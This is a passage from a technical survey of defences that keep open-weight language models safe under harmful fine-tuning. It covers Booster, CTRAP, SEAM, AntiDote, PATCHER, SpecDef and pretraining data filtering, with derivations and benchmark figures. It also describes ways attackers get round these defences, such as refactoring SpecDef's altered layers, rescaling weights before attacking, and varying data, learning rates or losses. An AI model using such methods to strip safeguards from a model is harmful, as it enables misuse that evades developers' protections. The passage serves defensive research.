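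where $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss. Subtracting one ordinary gradient from another therefore gives a Hessian-vector product with no second derivatives. It is also the product the defender needs. The fall in the harmful loss is about $s\|g\|$, and the gradient of $\|g\|$ is exactly $H\hat g$.

The term that Booster leaves out is

$$\frac{s}{\|g\|}\, H\,(I - \hat g \hat g^{\top})\,\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta - s\hat g).$$

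The matrix in brackets removes the component along $\hat g$. After a short step, the harmful gradient still points almost exactly along $\hat g$, so hardly anything remains. The term Booster omits is proportional to $s^2$, while the term it keeps is proportional to $s$. Equivalently, the step has a fixed length, so changing $\theta$ can only rotate it. The step already points in the steepest direction, so a slight rotation barely changes how far the loss falls.

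This requires both the fixed step length and the subtraction. With an ordinary step $\alpha g$, the approximation would halve the $Hg$ term, as it does in first-order MAML. Without the subtraction, the defender would only raise the harmful loss after the step, and most of the gradient would go into raising that loss before the step. Huang and colleagues tried something similar with cross-entropy before settling on Booster, but the loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word.

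The derivation also shows where Booster may go wrong. The term it omits is roughly $sh/\|g\|$ times the size of the term it keeps, where $h$ is the curvature. Booster is designed to make $\|g\|$ small, so the approximation gets worse as training succeeds. It certainly fails for long steps. When Huang and colleagues varied $s$, the share of unsafe answers after an attack was 4.7% at $s = 0.01$ and 8.3% at $s = 0.1$, but 72.4% at $s = 0.5$, compared with 31.8% when no step was simulated.

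A small harmful gradient can also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. On a bowl-shaped loss, Booster's extra term pulls the weights towards the harmful minimum, and only the alignment loss opposes this pull. Consistent with this, a model trained with Booster began the attack with a lower harmful loss than a normally aligned model, and its loss then fell more slowly.

Simulating only one step is also the extreme case of short-horizon bias. In the two-weight model with curvatures of 100 and 1, Booster's extra term is 10,000 times as large in the sharp direction as in the flat one, yet the flat direction matters more in long attacks.

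In Booster's original tests, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. A classifier then judged 8.3% of the Booster-trained model's answers to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 33.7% for a model with ordinary alignment. The protection was much weaker with 2,500 examples, when the figures were 50.9% and 75.3%. Alignment training with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory.

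Accuracy on the harmless task was unchanged, at about 93%, but Huang and colleagues did not report a broad test of the released model's ability. Hossain and colleagues found in *TamperBench* that Booster's default settings lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 percentage points and left harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score.

### CTRAP

The state that ruined Huang and colleagues' early experiment, a model that repeats one word whatever the prompt, is the state that CTRAP aims for after an attack. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that removing selected knowledge can't stop a model that learns quickly from learning it again. They would rather remove the ability to use language, but only if someone fine-tunes the model for harm. Their objective is

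$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{col}}(\theta - \alpha g), \qquad L_{\text{col}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over ordinary dialogues. Here $e$ is a fixed token, the word "error" in the published examples. The collapse loss $L_{\text{col}}$ is low when the model predicts "error" at every position, whatever came before. The alignment data includes ordinary helpful conversations, to keep the released model from collapsing or refusing everything.

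For a small step, the second part of the objective is approximately

$$L_{\text{col}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{col}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{col}}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right pushes the released model itself towards collapse, an unwanted effect that the alignment loss has to resist. The trap comes from the dot product, which training increases so that the harmful gradient and the collapse gradient point the same way. An attacker who follows the harmful gradient then also pushes the model towards collapse.

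The exact gradient of the trap has two parts, $-\alpha H_{\text{col}}\,g$ and $-\alpha H_{\text{att}}\nabla L_{\text{col}}$, where $H_{\text{col}}$ and $H_{\text{att}}$ are the Hessians of the collapse loss and the attacker's loss. Yi and colleagues report three gradient evaluations per update. These capture the first part, because the defender measures the collapse gradient after the attacker's step, but the second would need a separate Hessian-vector product. CTRAP therefore seems to train on about half of the trap's gradient. It also lacks a subtraction like Booster's to cancel the larger term that pushes the released model towards collapse. Training takes 2.8 times as long as ordinary alignment and uses 6.7 GB more memory.

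In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models for up to 1,000 steps on up to 500 examples, all harmful. The table gives the share of question-and-answer pairs that a classifier judged harmful after the longest attack.

| Model | Ordinary alignment | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.7% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning on harmless tasks still worked. Compared with ordinary alignment, average accuracy was 0.7 points lower on news classification, the same on school mathematics and slightly higher on sentiment classification. As with Booster, these figures cover tasks a customer might train for, not the released model's general ability.

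The results on Llama-2-7B cast some doubt on the mechanism. The share of harmful answers was 2.7% after an attack with 300 examples, 12.8% with 400 and 30.7% with 500. If harmful training steadily destroyed the model, the share should stay low as examples are added, because the classifier treats strings of "error" as harmless. Instead, attacks with more examples produced more answers coherent enough to count as harmful. Yi and colleagues also write that the collapse loss rises as the trap takes effect, the reverse of what their formula implies. However, the sample answers they print do consist almost entirely of the word "error".

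In the same tests, Booster worked well only against mild attacks. On Llama-2-7B, it kept the harmful share at 3.1% on average when harmful examples made up 5% to 25% of the data. When all the data was harmful, the share rose from 4.1% at 200 examples to 68.4% at 500, above the 52.6% for ordinary alignment.

### SEAM

CTRAP aligns the harmful gradient with a gradient that leads to collapse. SEAM has nearly the same effect by turning the harmful gradient away from the one that improves ordinary ability. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on benign ones. A harmful fine-tuning step with a small learning rate $\alpha$ changes the benign loss by about $-\alpha\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, every such step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss.

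Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train for this directly, by minimising

$$L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda_2\, c(\theta), \qquad c = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

The cosine $c$ is $-1$ when the gradients are exactly opposed. The first term raises the harmful loss, with a logarithm to keep it from growing uncontrollably. The attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps to bring that loss down, and the damage to general ability builds up over those steps. The second term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o. It also keeps the model usable. Without it, general ability fell to about the level of random guessing.

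Minimising a function of gradients requires second derivatives. With $\hat g_a$ and $\hat g_b$ for the gradients scaled to length 1, the gradient of the cosine is

$$\nabla c = \frac{H_a(\hat g_b - c\,\hat g_a)}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{H_b(\hat g_a - c\,\hat g_b)}{\|g_b\|}.$$

SEAM estimates each Hessian-vector product from two ordinary gradients a short distance apart:

$$H_a v \approx \frac{g_a(\theta + \epsilon v) - g_a(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

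This is the device hidden in Booster's subtraction, used deliberately. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in $\nabla c$ is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{M_a}{\|g_a\|} + \frac{M_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)$$

plus terms of order $\epsilon^2$, where $M_a$ and $M_b$ measure how quickly the two Hessians change from place to place. They use $\epsilon = 0.001$. Values of 0.01 or more damaged the released model or weakened the trap, as did $10^{-6}$, where the two gradients are so close together that rounding errors matter.

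The cosine term takes four gradients per update, and the other two terms take one each. Adding the cosine term therefore raised the total from two gradients to six and roughly tripled the training time. Training lasted 500 updates.

SEAM reportedly reduces a model's abilities only slightly. With SEAM, Llama-2-7B's average over four standard tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the score it reached on school mathematics after benign fine-tuning fell from 18.8% to 17.3%.

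In the most demanding test they describe in detail, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on half the harm categories in BeaverTails and attacked it with the other half. The attacks differed only in their learning rate. "Ability" is the average over the same four tests.

| Learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
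| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model's ability stayed between 48.8% and 51.9% throughout, so the collapse in the last column comes from the defence. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. By that rule, the gentlest attack in the table narrowly succeeded.

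An attacker's obvious response is to add benign data, whose gradient repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues tried mixtures with up to 20% harmful examples. General ability stayed at 50.8%, and harmfulness was only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Because the trap did not destroy the model, SEAM's resistance in this test probably came from its refusal and unlearning terms. They report that SEAM also resisted attacks that added a benign task to the training loss or noise to the gradients. They leave for future work attacks designed specifically to preserve ability.

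SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but no term in its objective keeps the gradients opposed once an attack has moved the weights some distance away. It is hard to say how far the effect extends, because the default attacks lasted 250 steps and neither Hossain and colleagues nor Zloczower and colleagues tested SEAM.

### AntiDote

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the language model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA correction that should make the model comply. Adding this correction to the model's weights directly gives the attacked weights $\theta_{\text{adv}}$.

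Training alternates between two players. In the adversary's turn, the defender's weights stay fixed and the hypernetwork learns to produce corrections that make the model prefer the harmful response $y_h$ to the refusal $y_r$. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed and the defender minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_h \mid x)\big),$$

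so that the model prefers the refusal even with the hostile correction in place. This resembles the loss TAR uses for refusals, without the comparison with the original model. The defender also minimises the ordinary loss on general tasks and a penalty for drifting from the base model's predictions. It computes both with the correction removed, so the attack does not interfere with them.

This method has no chain of attack steps, so there is no long product of matrices to store or approximate. Each training round computes one gradient for the adversary and two for the defender. The defender trains only its own LoRA correction, which saves more memory. For a 12-billion-parameter model, Sanyal and colleagues report that the method uses 73.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 82.5 GB for Booster, and that the two have similar running times.

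It is less clear whether the hypernetwork is a good substitute for an attacker. It is stronger in one way, because it can make a different correction for every prompt, while someone who fine-tunes a model must find one change that works for all of them. But it only produces low-rank corrections of a kind it has learned to make. A real attacker can update every weight for thousands of steps, and may find changes that the hypernetwork never produces.

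The published fine-tuning tests don't settle this, because they used data that was only 20% harmful. Sanyal and colleagues applied AntiDote to ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the largest, Gemma-3-27B, gave unsafe answers 9.8% of the time with AntiDote, compared with 44.2% with ordinary alignment, 33.0% with TAR and 13.5% with Booster. AntiDote usually beat Booster by a few points, but Booster had the lower rate on Aya Expanse 8B (9.6% against 9.8%) and after fine-tuning on school mathematics (6.5% against 8.8%). They reported that AntiDote reduced general ability by less than 0.5%.

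### Four loss templates

By 2026, Zloczower and colleagues had examined fifteen of these methods, twelve of them published since 2025, and found four basic loss functions, or templates, among them. Each template either adds a term to a standard alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ or changes where that loss is measured. In their notation, $L_{\text{align}}$ covers both refusals and ordinary ability.

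| Template | Main ingredient | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| 2. Information removal | $-\beta L_{\text{att}}(\theta) + \gamma R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| 3. Look-ahead | $\lambda R(\theta')$, where $\theta'$ is the model after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP, Antibody, part of KT-IPA |
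| 4. Coupling trap | $L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$, which ties harmful progress to benign damage | SEAM, SDD |

The first template is ordinary adversarial training, except that the disturbance is applied to the weights or activations instead of the input. The model must stay aligned under any change $\delta$ within a limited set $\Delta$. LoX is only an analogue, because it strengthens the weight changes that alignment made and does no further training. In the second template, $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. The third is the bi-level problem itself, which can be used for anchoring, where $R$ rewards refusals or a high harmful loss after the simulated attack, or for self-destruction, where $R$ rewards a useless model, as in CTRAP.

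Some of the templates overlap. AntiDote's hostile corrections are both a limited set of weight changes and the output of a simulated attacker. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the first template in their table but discuss it under the third. CTRAP also looks much like a coupling trap when its objective is expanded.

They argue more broadly that every template contains a limited model of the attacker: a bounded change, the activations as they are before release, a short attack, or a link between two losses at particular weights. After release, nothing maintains the protection, and an attacker who keeps training can move the weights out of the region where it holds. This is a good reason to expect protection to erode, but it applies to anything trained on finite data. They needed an experiment to find out whether the erosion takes 500 steps or 5 million.

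### The 72-run test

Zloczower and colleagues chose six defences from three of the templates. Booster and CTRAP represent the third. The other four are:

- Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations.
- VAA, which trains under small changes to the weights and gives extra attention to the group of examples on which the model is currently doing worse.
- SAM-unlearning, which unlearns harmful responses under small, unfavourable changes to the weights.
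- SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that fine-tuning it for harm should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

They applied each defence to four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned every defended model, and its undefended counterpart, with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. They did this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models. Each attack lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through the data. At 21 points in each attack, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT on 1,000 held-out prompts, and ability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

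In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Some increase was almost inevitable because the models started close to zero, so a comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes through the data, and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the choice of defence, or having one at all, made practically no difference.

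In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. Each step of that pass used examples the model had not seen before, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of longer training from that of more data, though an attacker can usually get both.

Attacks sometimes increased the defended model's ability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. The fine-tuning had presumably repaired some of the damage the defence had done.

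VAA on Zephyr was the main exception, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, the defence had already reduced the model's ability to 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and the strongest attack reduced it further to 0.378. As with the TAR model in *TamperBench*, the model may appear safe partly because it is less capable.

In other runs the attacker gained harmfulness but lost ability. At the highest learning rate, Qwen3 with VAA reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241 as its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have little use for the final model but could keep an earlier checkpoint. CTRAP is supposed to cause this kind of collapse, but it caused a much smaller one. On Zephyr at the same learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The attack used purely harmful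 data, which should have triggered the trap as strongly as possible.

Zloczower and colleagues point out most of the experiment's limits. They ran each attack with one random seed, one dataset and one training objective. They chose the settings for four of the defences partly on the same 600 questions they later used to measure ability. For Booster and CTRAP they took the last checkpoint saved in training, so better-tuned versions might last longer. SAM-unlearning was originally a method for removing hazardous biology knowledge, and they had to adapt it to refusals.

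They also didn't test MLAC or TAR. The two look-ahead defences they tested each simulate one step, while the attacks ran for more than 3,000. A method trained against 64 steps, or several hundred, might erode more slowly, but the experiment didn't measure this.

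## 2026: longer simulated attacks and the limits of slowing fine-tuning

Longer simulated attacks gave TAR longer protection, but running one for every update to the starting weights soon takes too much computation. In June 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which runs one long attack and reuses it for hundreds of updates. Other research that year examined how much a defence can achieve by slowing fine-tuning, and whether keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better.

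### Reusing one long attack

PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful examples for $K = 300$ steps and records how far the weights moved, $\delta = \theta_K - \theta$. In the defence stage, it holds this "attack vector" fixed and makes 1,000 updates to the starting weights, each of which lowers

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

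where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on safe responses to harmful requests. Then it runs a new attack from the updated weights. The whole cycle repeats 15 times.

TAR also treats an attack as a fixed displacement, but only for a single update. PATCHER keeps the displacement for 1,000 updates, so it needs 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each update would take 4.5 million. Each update also takes two gradients, one with the attack vector added and one without. Including the attack steps, the average is 2.3 gradients per update, compared with about 80 for TAR. A parallel version runs 500-step attacks on separate GPUs while the defence continues with a slightly out-of-date attack vector. This cuts training time by 31% but needs about twice as much memory in total.

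PATCHER's developers ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They taught the base version to follow instructions but not to refuse, and then applied each defence. The main test attack fine-tuned all the weights for $T = 2{,}000$ steps on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The table gives the share of requests in three harmful sets that drew a fully harmful answer after the attack, and the time and memory that training took.

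| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% | 1.0 hours | 35 GB |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 hours | 36 GB |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% | 3.3 hours | 54 GB |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% | 2.5 hours | 71 GB |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 2.3 hours | 44 GB |

The TAR row is probably unfair to TAR. TAR's refusal version is meant for a model that already refuses harmful requests, but here it had to teach refusal from scratch in 250 updates, while the other methods had 15,000. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory running TAR on Llama-3-8B, so they used an official TAR model instead. After the attack, PATCHER's attack success rate on AdvBench was the lowest of the five methods but still 56.4%, compared with 80.8% for the official TAR model and 90.7% for ordinary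 alignment.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The table uses grades from the language model Qwen3-Max, by which PATCHER reduced the average success rate over the three sets from 51% to 21%, or by about three fifths. When four other language models graded the same test, the average was 14% to 22% for ordinary alignment and 10% to 17% for PATCHER, a reduction of about a quarter.

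PATCHER does not seem to reduce general ability much compared with ordinary alignment, but the evidence is limited. After attacks that mixed harmful examples with general instructions, it scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for ordinary alignment. With programming instructions in the mix, the scores were 29.8% and 26.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so these models had little general knowledge left to compare. PATCHER's developers report no MMLU scores from before the attack, which would show how much the defence itself reduced general ability. PATCHER also made the released model harder to jailbreak without fine-tuning, whereas TAR had made it easier. One automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on 15.0% of AdvBench requests against PATCHER, compared with 53.5% against ordinary alignment.

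### The error bound

PATCHER uses the first-order approximation, and its developers derive a limit on how wrong this can be. The true meta-gradient $g_T$ describes how the starting weights affect the outer loss after a test attack of $T$ steps. The defender uses $\hat g = \nabla L_{\text{outer}}(\theta_K)$ instead, measured after a simulated attack of $K$ steps. The relative error is

$$\sigma = \frac{\|\hat g - g_T\|}{\|g_T\|}.$$

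The bound needs several assumptions. Both attacks use plain gradient descent with the same data and the same learning rate $\alpha$, and the simulated attack is no longer than the real one. Along the way, the curvature of the attacker's loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the curvature of the outer loss never exceeds $M_{\text{out}}$. Between steps $K$ and $T$, the attacker's gradient is at most $G$ times as large as the outer gradient. Finally, $\alpha M$ and $\alpha M_{\text{out}} G$ are both below 1. Then

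$$\sigma \le (1 - \alpha M)^{-T}\,(1 - \alpha M_{\text{out}} G)^{-(T-K)} - 1 \;\approx\; \alpha M T + \alpha M_{\text{out}} G\,(T - K),$$

where the approximation holds for a small learning rate.

The first term comes from dropping the Hessians and grows with the length of the test attack, however long the simulation is. The second comes from the gap between the two lengths, and a defender can remove it by simulating the full attack. That leaves the factor in the paper's central lemma, $(1 - \alpha M)^{-T} - 1$. It arises because each step of the exact backward pass can shrink the gradient to as little as $1 - \alpha M$ times its size, and the first-order approximation ignores this shrinking.

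If $\alpha M = 0.001$, the lemma's factor is about 0.07 for a 64-step attack, 0.35 for 300 steps, 1.7 for 1,000 and 6.4 for 2,000. It passes 1 at about 693 steps. While the factor is below 1, the estimated gradient is certain to point at least partly in the right direction, so a small enough update will improve the defence against the $T$-step attack. Once it exceeds 1, the estimate could point the wrong way.

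The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, so a bound above 1 does not mean that the estimate is bad. In the earlier model with two weights, the first-order estimate after 64 steps has a relative error of 0.15, while the lemma's bound is about 850. Even a large error can be harmless. For the single-weight quadratic, the error equals the bound, but the estimate is too large rather than wrong in sign.

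The bound doesn't explain PATCHER's results very well either. Suppose $\alpha M_{\text{out}} G$ is also 0.001 and the test attack lasts 2,000 steps. Lengthening the simulation from 64 steps to 300 lowers the full bound from about 50 to about 40, and neither value guarantees anything. The assumption about $G$ also becomes harder to meet as the defence improves, because the outer gradient at the attacked weights shrinks and $G$ has to grow. The experiments are better evidence that length matters. Robustness was poor with 50 simulated steps, improved quickly up to 300, and improved less after that. The PATCHER paper suggests that, in long attacks, differences between the defender's data and the attacker's make the simulated and real attacks diverge.

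In a second result, reusing the attack vector for $R$ updates adds a term of about $\alpha^2 M M_{\text{out}} T R$ to the bound when the simulated and test attacks have the same length. The developers describe this as a second-order effect, but 1,000 updates are enough to make it large. With $\alpha M$ and $\alpha M_{\text{out}}$ both at 0.001 and 300-step attacks, the full bound is 0.35 for a fresh vector, 0.46 after 200 updates, 0.75 after 500 and 2.4 after 1,000. The value 0.001 is only an illustration, but the test results followed a similar pattern. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 8.8% when PATCHER replaced the vector every 200 updates, 11.0% at 500 and 18.2% at 1,000. The main results use the 1,000-update setting, which takes the least compute of the three but is the least robust on all three sets of requests.

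### Simulating too few kinds of attack

All of PATCHER's simulated attacks train on the same source of harmful data, with the same optimiser, learning rate and loss. The main test attack also took its harmful examples from BeaverTails and used the same learning rate, and protection was weaker when the attacker did something different:

- **Different data.** With harmful examples from two other collections, the success rate on AdvBench was 37.1% and 71.4%, compared with 70.4% and 76.1% for ordinary alignment.
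- **A higher learning rate.** The average success rate over the three sets of requests rose to as much as 64%, compared with 80% for ordinary alignment.
- **A different training loss.** Average success rates ranged from 28% to 45% for PATCHER and from 21% to 47% for ordinary alignment. In two of the four tests, PATCHER did worse.

Casper and colleagues criticise adversarial defences in general, including TAR and Booster, for training against only a narrow class of tampering. They suggest that training against a more diverse set might give protection that generalises better, but they also acknowledge that training after the fact may never remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough. By their reading, the best defences have resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders tested them. Attackers can also prune the weights, store them at lower precision or merge the model with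 another, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against these methods.

PATCHER could help here because only about 13% of its gradient computations go into simulated attacks. A defender could use a different kind of attack in each of the 15 rounds without increasing that share, and PATCHER's developers suggest adding attackers with other learning rates, optimisers and losses. But the defence relies on each attack vector being a good guide to the next, and they have not shown that this would hold if successive attacks were very different.

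### Curvature and the speed of fine-tuning

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of how fast gradient descent converges to consider three ways a defender could slow fine-tuning. The defender could look for a bad local minimum, where training gets stuck, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find. The defender could move the weights further from a harmful solution, but pre-trained models start close to solutions for most tasks. The third option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

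High curvature in any direction limits the learning rate, as the earlier quadratic showed. With a largest curvature of $M$, a safe learning rate is about $1/M$, and each step in a direction with curvature $h$ then removes only a fraction $h/M$ of the remaining distance. Raising the curvature in a single direction can therefore slow progress in all the others. For the best method that uses only gradients, on a loss that curves upwards everywhere, the number of steps that guarantees a loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is about

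$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2}{\epsilon}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum. This many steps is always enough, but a particular attacker may need fewer, so the formula is not a guarantee of resistance.

Measuring the curvature of a large network takes a lot of computation. Rosati and colleagues derive a lower limit on it from the network's weight matrices. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Increasing the largest singular value of one matrix raises this limit for the whole network, provided the matrix lines up well enough with its neighbours.

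Their defence, SpecDef, uses this directly. It picks a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a huge factor $s$, and adds a layer after each to cancel the change. In a chain of single weights, this means replacing a weight $b$ with $sb$ and following it with a new weight $1/s$. The output stays the same, but it is $s$ times as sensitive to the new weight as it would be if the two weights were $b$ and $1$. For a squared-error loss, the curvature in that direction is $s^2$ times as large. SpecDef requires no simulated attack or training, and altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

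With SpecDef's multiplier set to $s = 10{,}000$ on Llama-3.1-8B, every attempt to relearn hazardous biology at five different learning rates at least doubled the model's perplexity within about 20 steps, and the average WMDP biosecurity score stayed below 25%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from BeaverTails was harder to stop. With the same multiplier, some runs at four of the five learning rates avoided this collapse, and the average harmfulness score reached 62% at the lowest rate. With a multiplier of a million, every run collapsed. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points for multipliers from 1,000 to a billion. But SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning. In July 2026, Rosati and several co-authors published a paper on controlling curvature for chosen kinds of data.

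### A limit on defences that raise curvature

SpecDef is also easy to undo for anyone who recognises it, because the attacker can recombine each altered layer with the one that cancels it. A defender might try to hide the change, but Rosati and colleagues prove that this would not help for long. They first show that, under common assumptions about the inputs and the network's other components, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. They then show that an attacker can spread a large singular value over several layers. Splitting each matrix into $k$ factors reduces a largest singular value of $s$ to

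$$s^{1/k},$$

and requires at most $k - 1$ extra layers for each original one. With $s$ equal to a million, three factors bring it down to 100.

The computation the attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the size of the model, but only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and ten times larger for 10 million. In the largest case with reported timings, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can prevent accidental loss of safeguards and may deter attackers with little skill or money, but offer no security against determined ones.

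This limit does not apply directly to TAR. Rosati and colleagues examined several existing defences, including TAR, and found that the singular values of the weight matrices were much the same as in the undefended model, so these defences had not raised the curvature in this way. They suspect that the defences instead make the loss unusually flat in the directions that matter for the harmful task, so that fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates achieves little.

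They tested this by slightly rescaling some layers of each defended model, without changing its output, and then attacking it. RMU and RepNoise had both kept the WMDP score below 60% for 510 steps, but after the rescaling the score passed 60% in fewer than 30 steps for both. The result for TAR was less clear, because its runs ended after about 70 steps at an average score of 51%, and the attack had damaged the model in at least one of them. The undefended model also learned five times faster after rescaling, so part of the effect is unrelated to the defences. Still, TAR and PATCHER both simulate an attacker who starts from the released weights as they are, and a real attacker can change them first.

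The same paper has new evidence on how well TAR resists attacks within 500 steps, which earlier tests had left unclear. At the lowest of five learning rates, a TAR model scored 31% on WMDP biosecurity questions after 510 steps. At the other four, its score reached 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps, compared with 10 to 30 for an undefended model. TAR made these attacks roughly three to seven times longer but did not delay them for hundreds of steps.

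### Filtering the training data

All these defences start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge or could easily recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter discarded any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A less strict version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier to keep more of the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

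O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers related to the blocked knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest runs had 20 times as many steps as TAR's usual test attack. The filtered models resisted better than unfiltered ones protected with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

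They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and ran a second test in which the model rates each answer separately. Studies that use the full set, including the tests of TAR, may count some of this guesswork as hazardous knowledge.

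O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate to train, and did poorly in earlier independent tests. Rosati and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the strongly filtered model and a TAR model. At the highest learning rate they tried, the filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60% and the TAR model took 66. The two started from different base models, so the difference can't be attributed to the defence alone. At a lower learning rate, the filtered model was still at 48% after 510 steps, but a version of the attack with less noisy gradients brought it above 60% in about 200.

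Both results are far short of 10,000 steps. One possible reason is the training material, since learning from biology papers is a slow way to get better at answering questions. An attacker with material closer to the final task may need much less of it. O'Brien and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is data rather than computation. They note that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to obtain.

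Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in the released model, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtering also does not seem to work for tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn without specialised knowledge. It therefore cannot replace TAR's refusal version or PATCHER. Casper and colleagues add that results vary with the details, and cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

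Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who already has a trained model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to stop an existing model from acquiring a chosen capability through later training on clean data.

### Rewriting a filtered model

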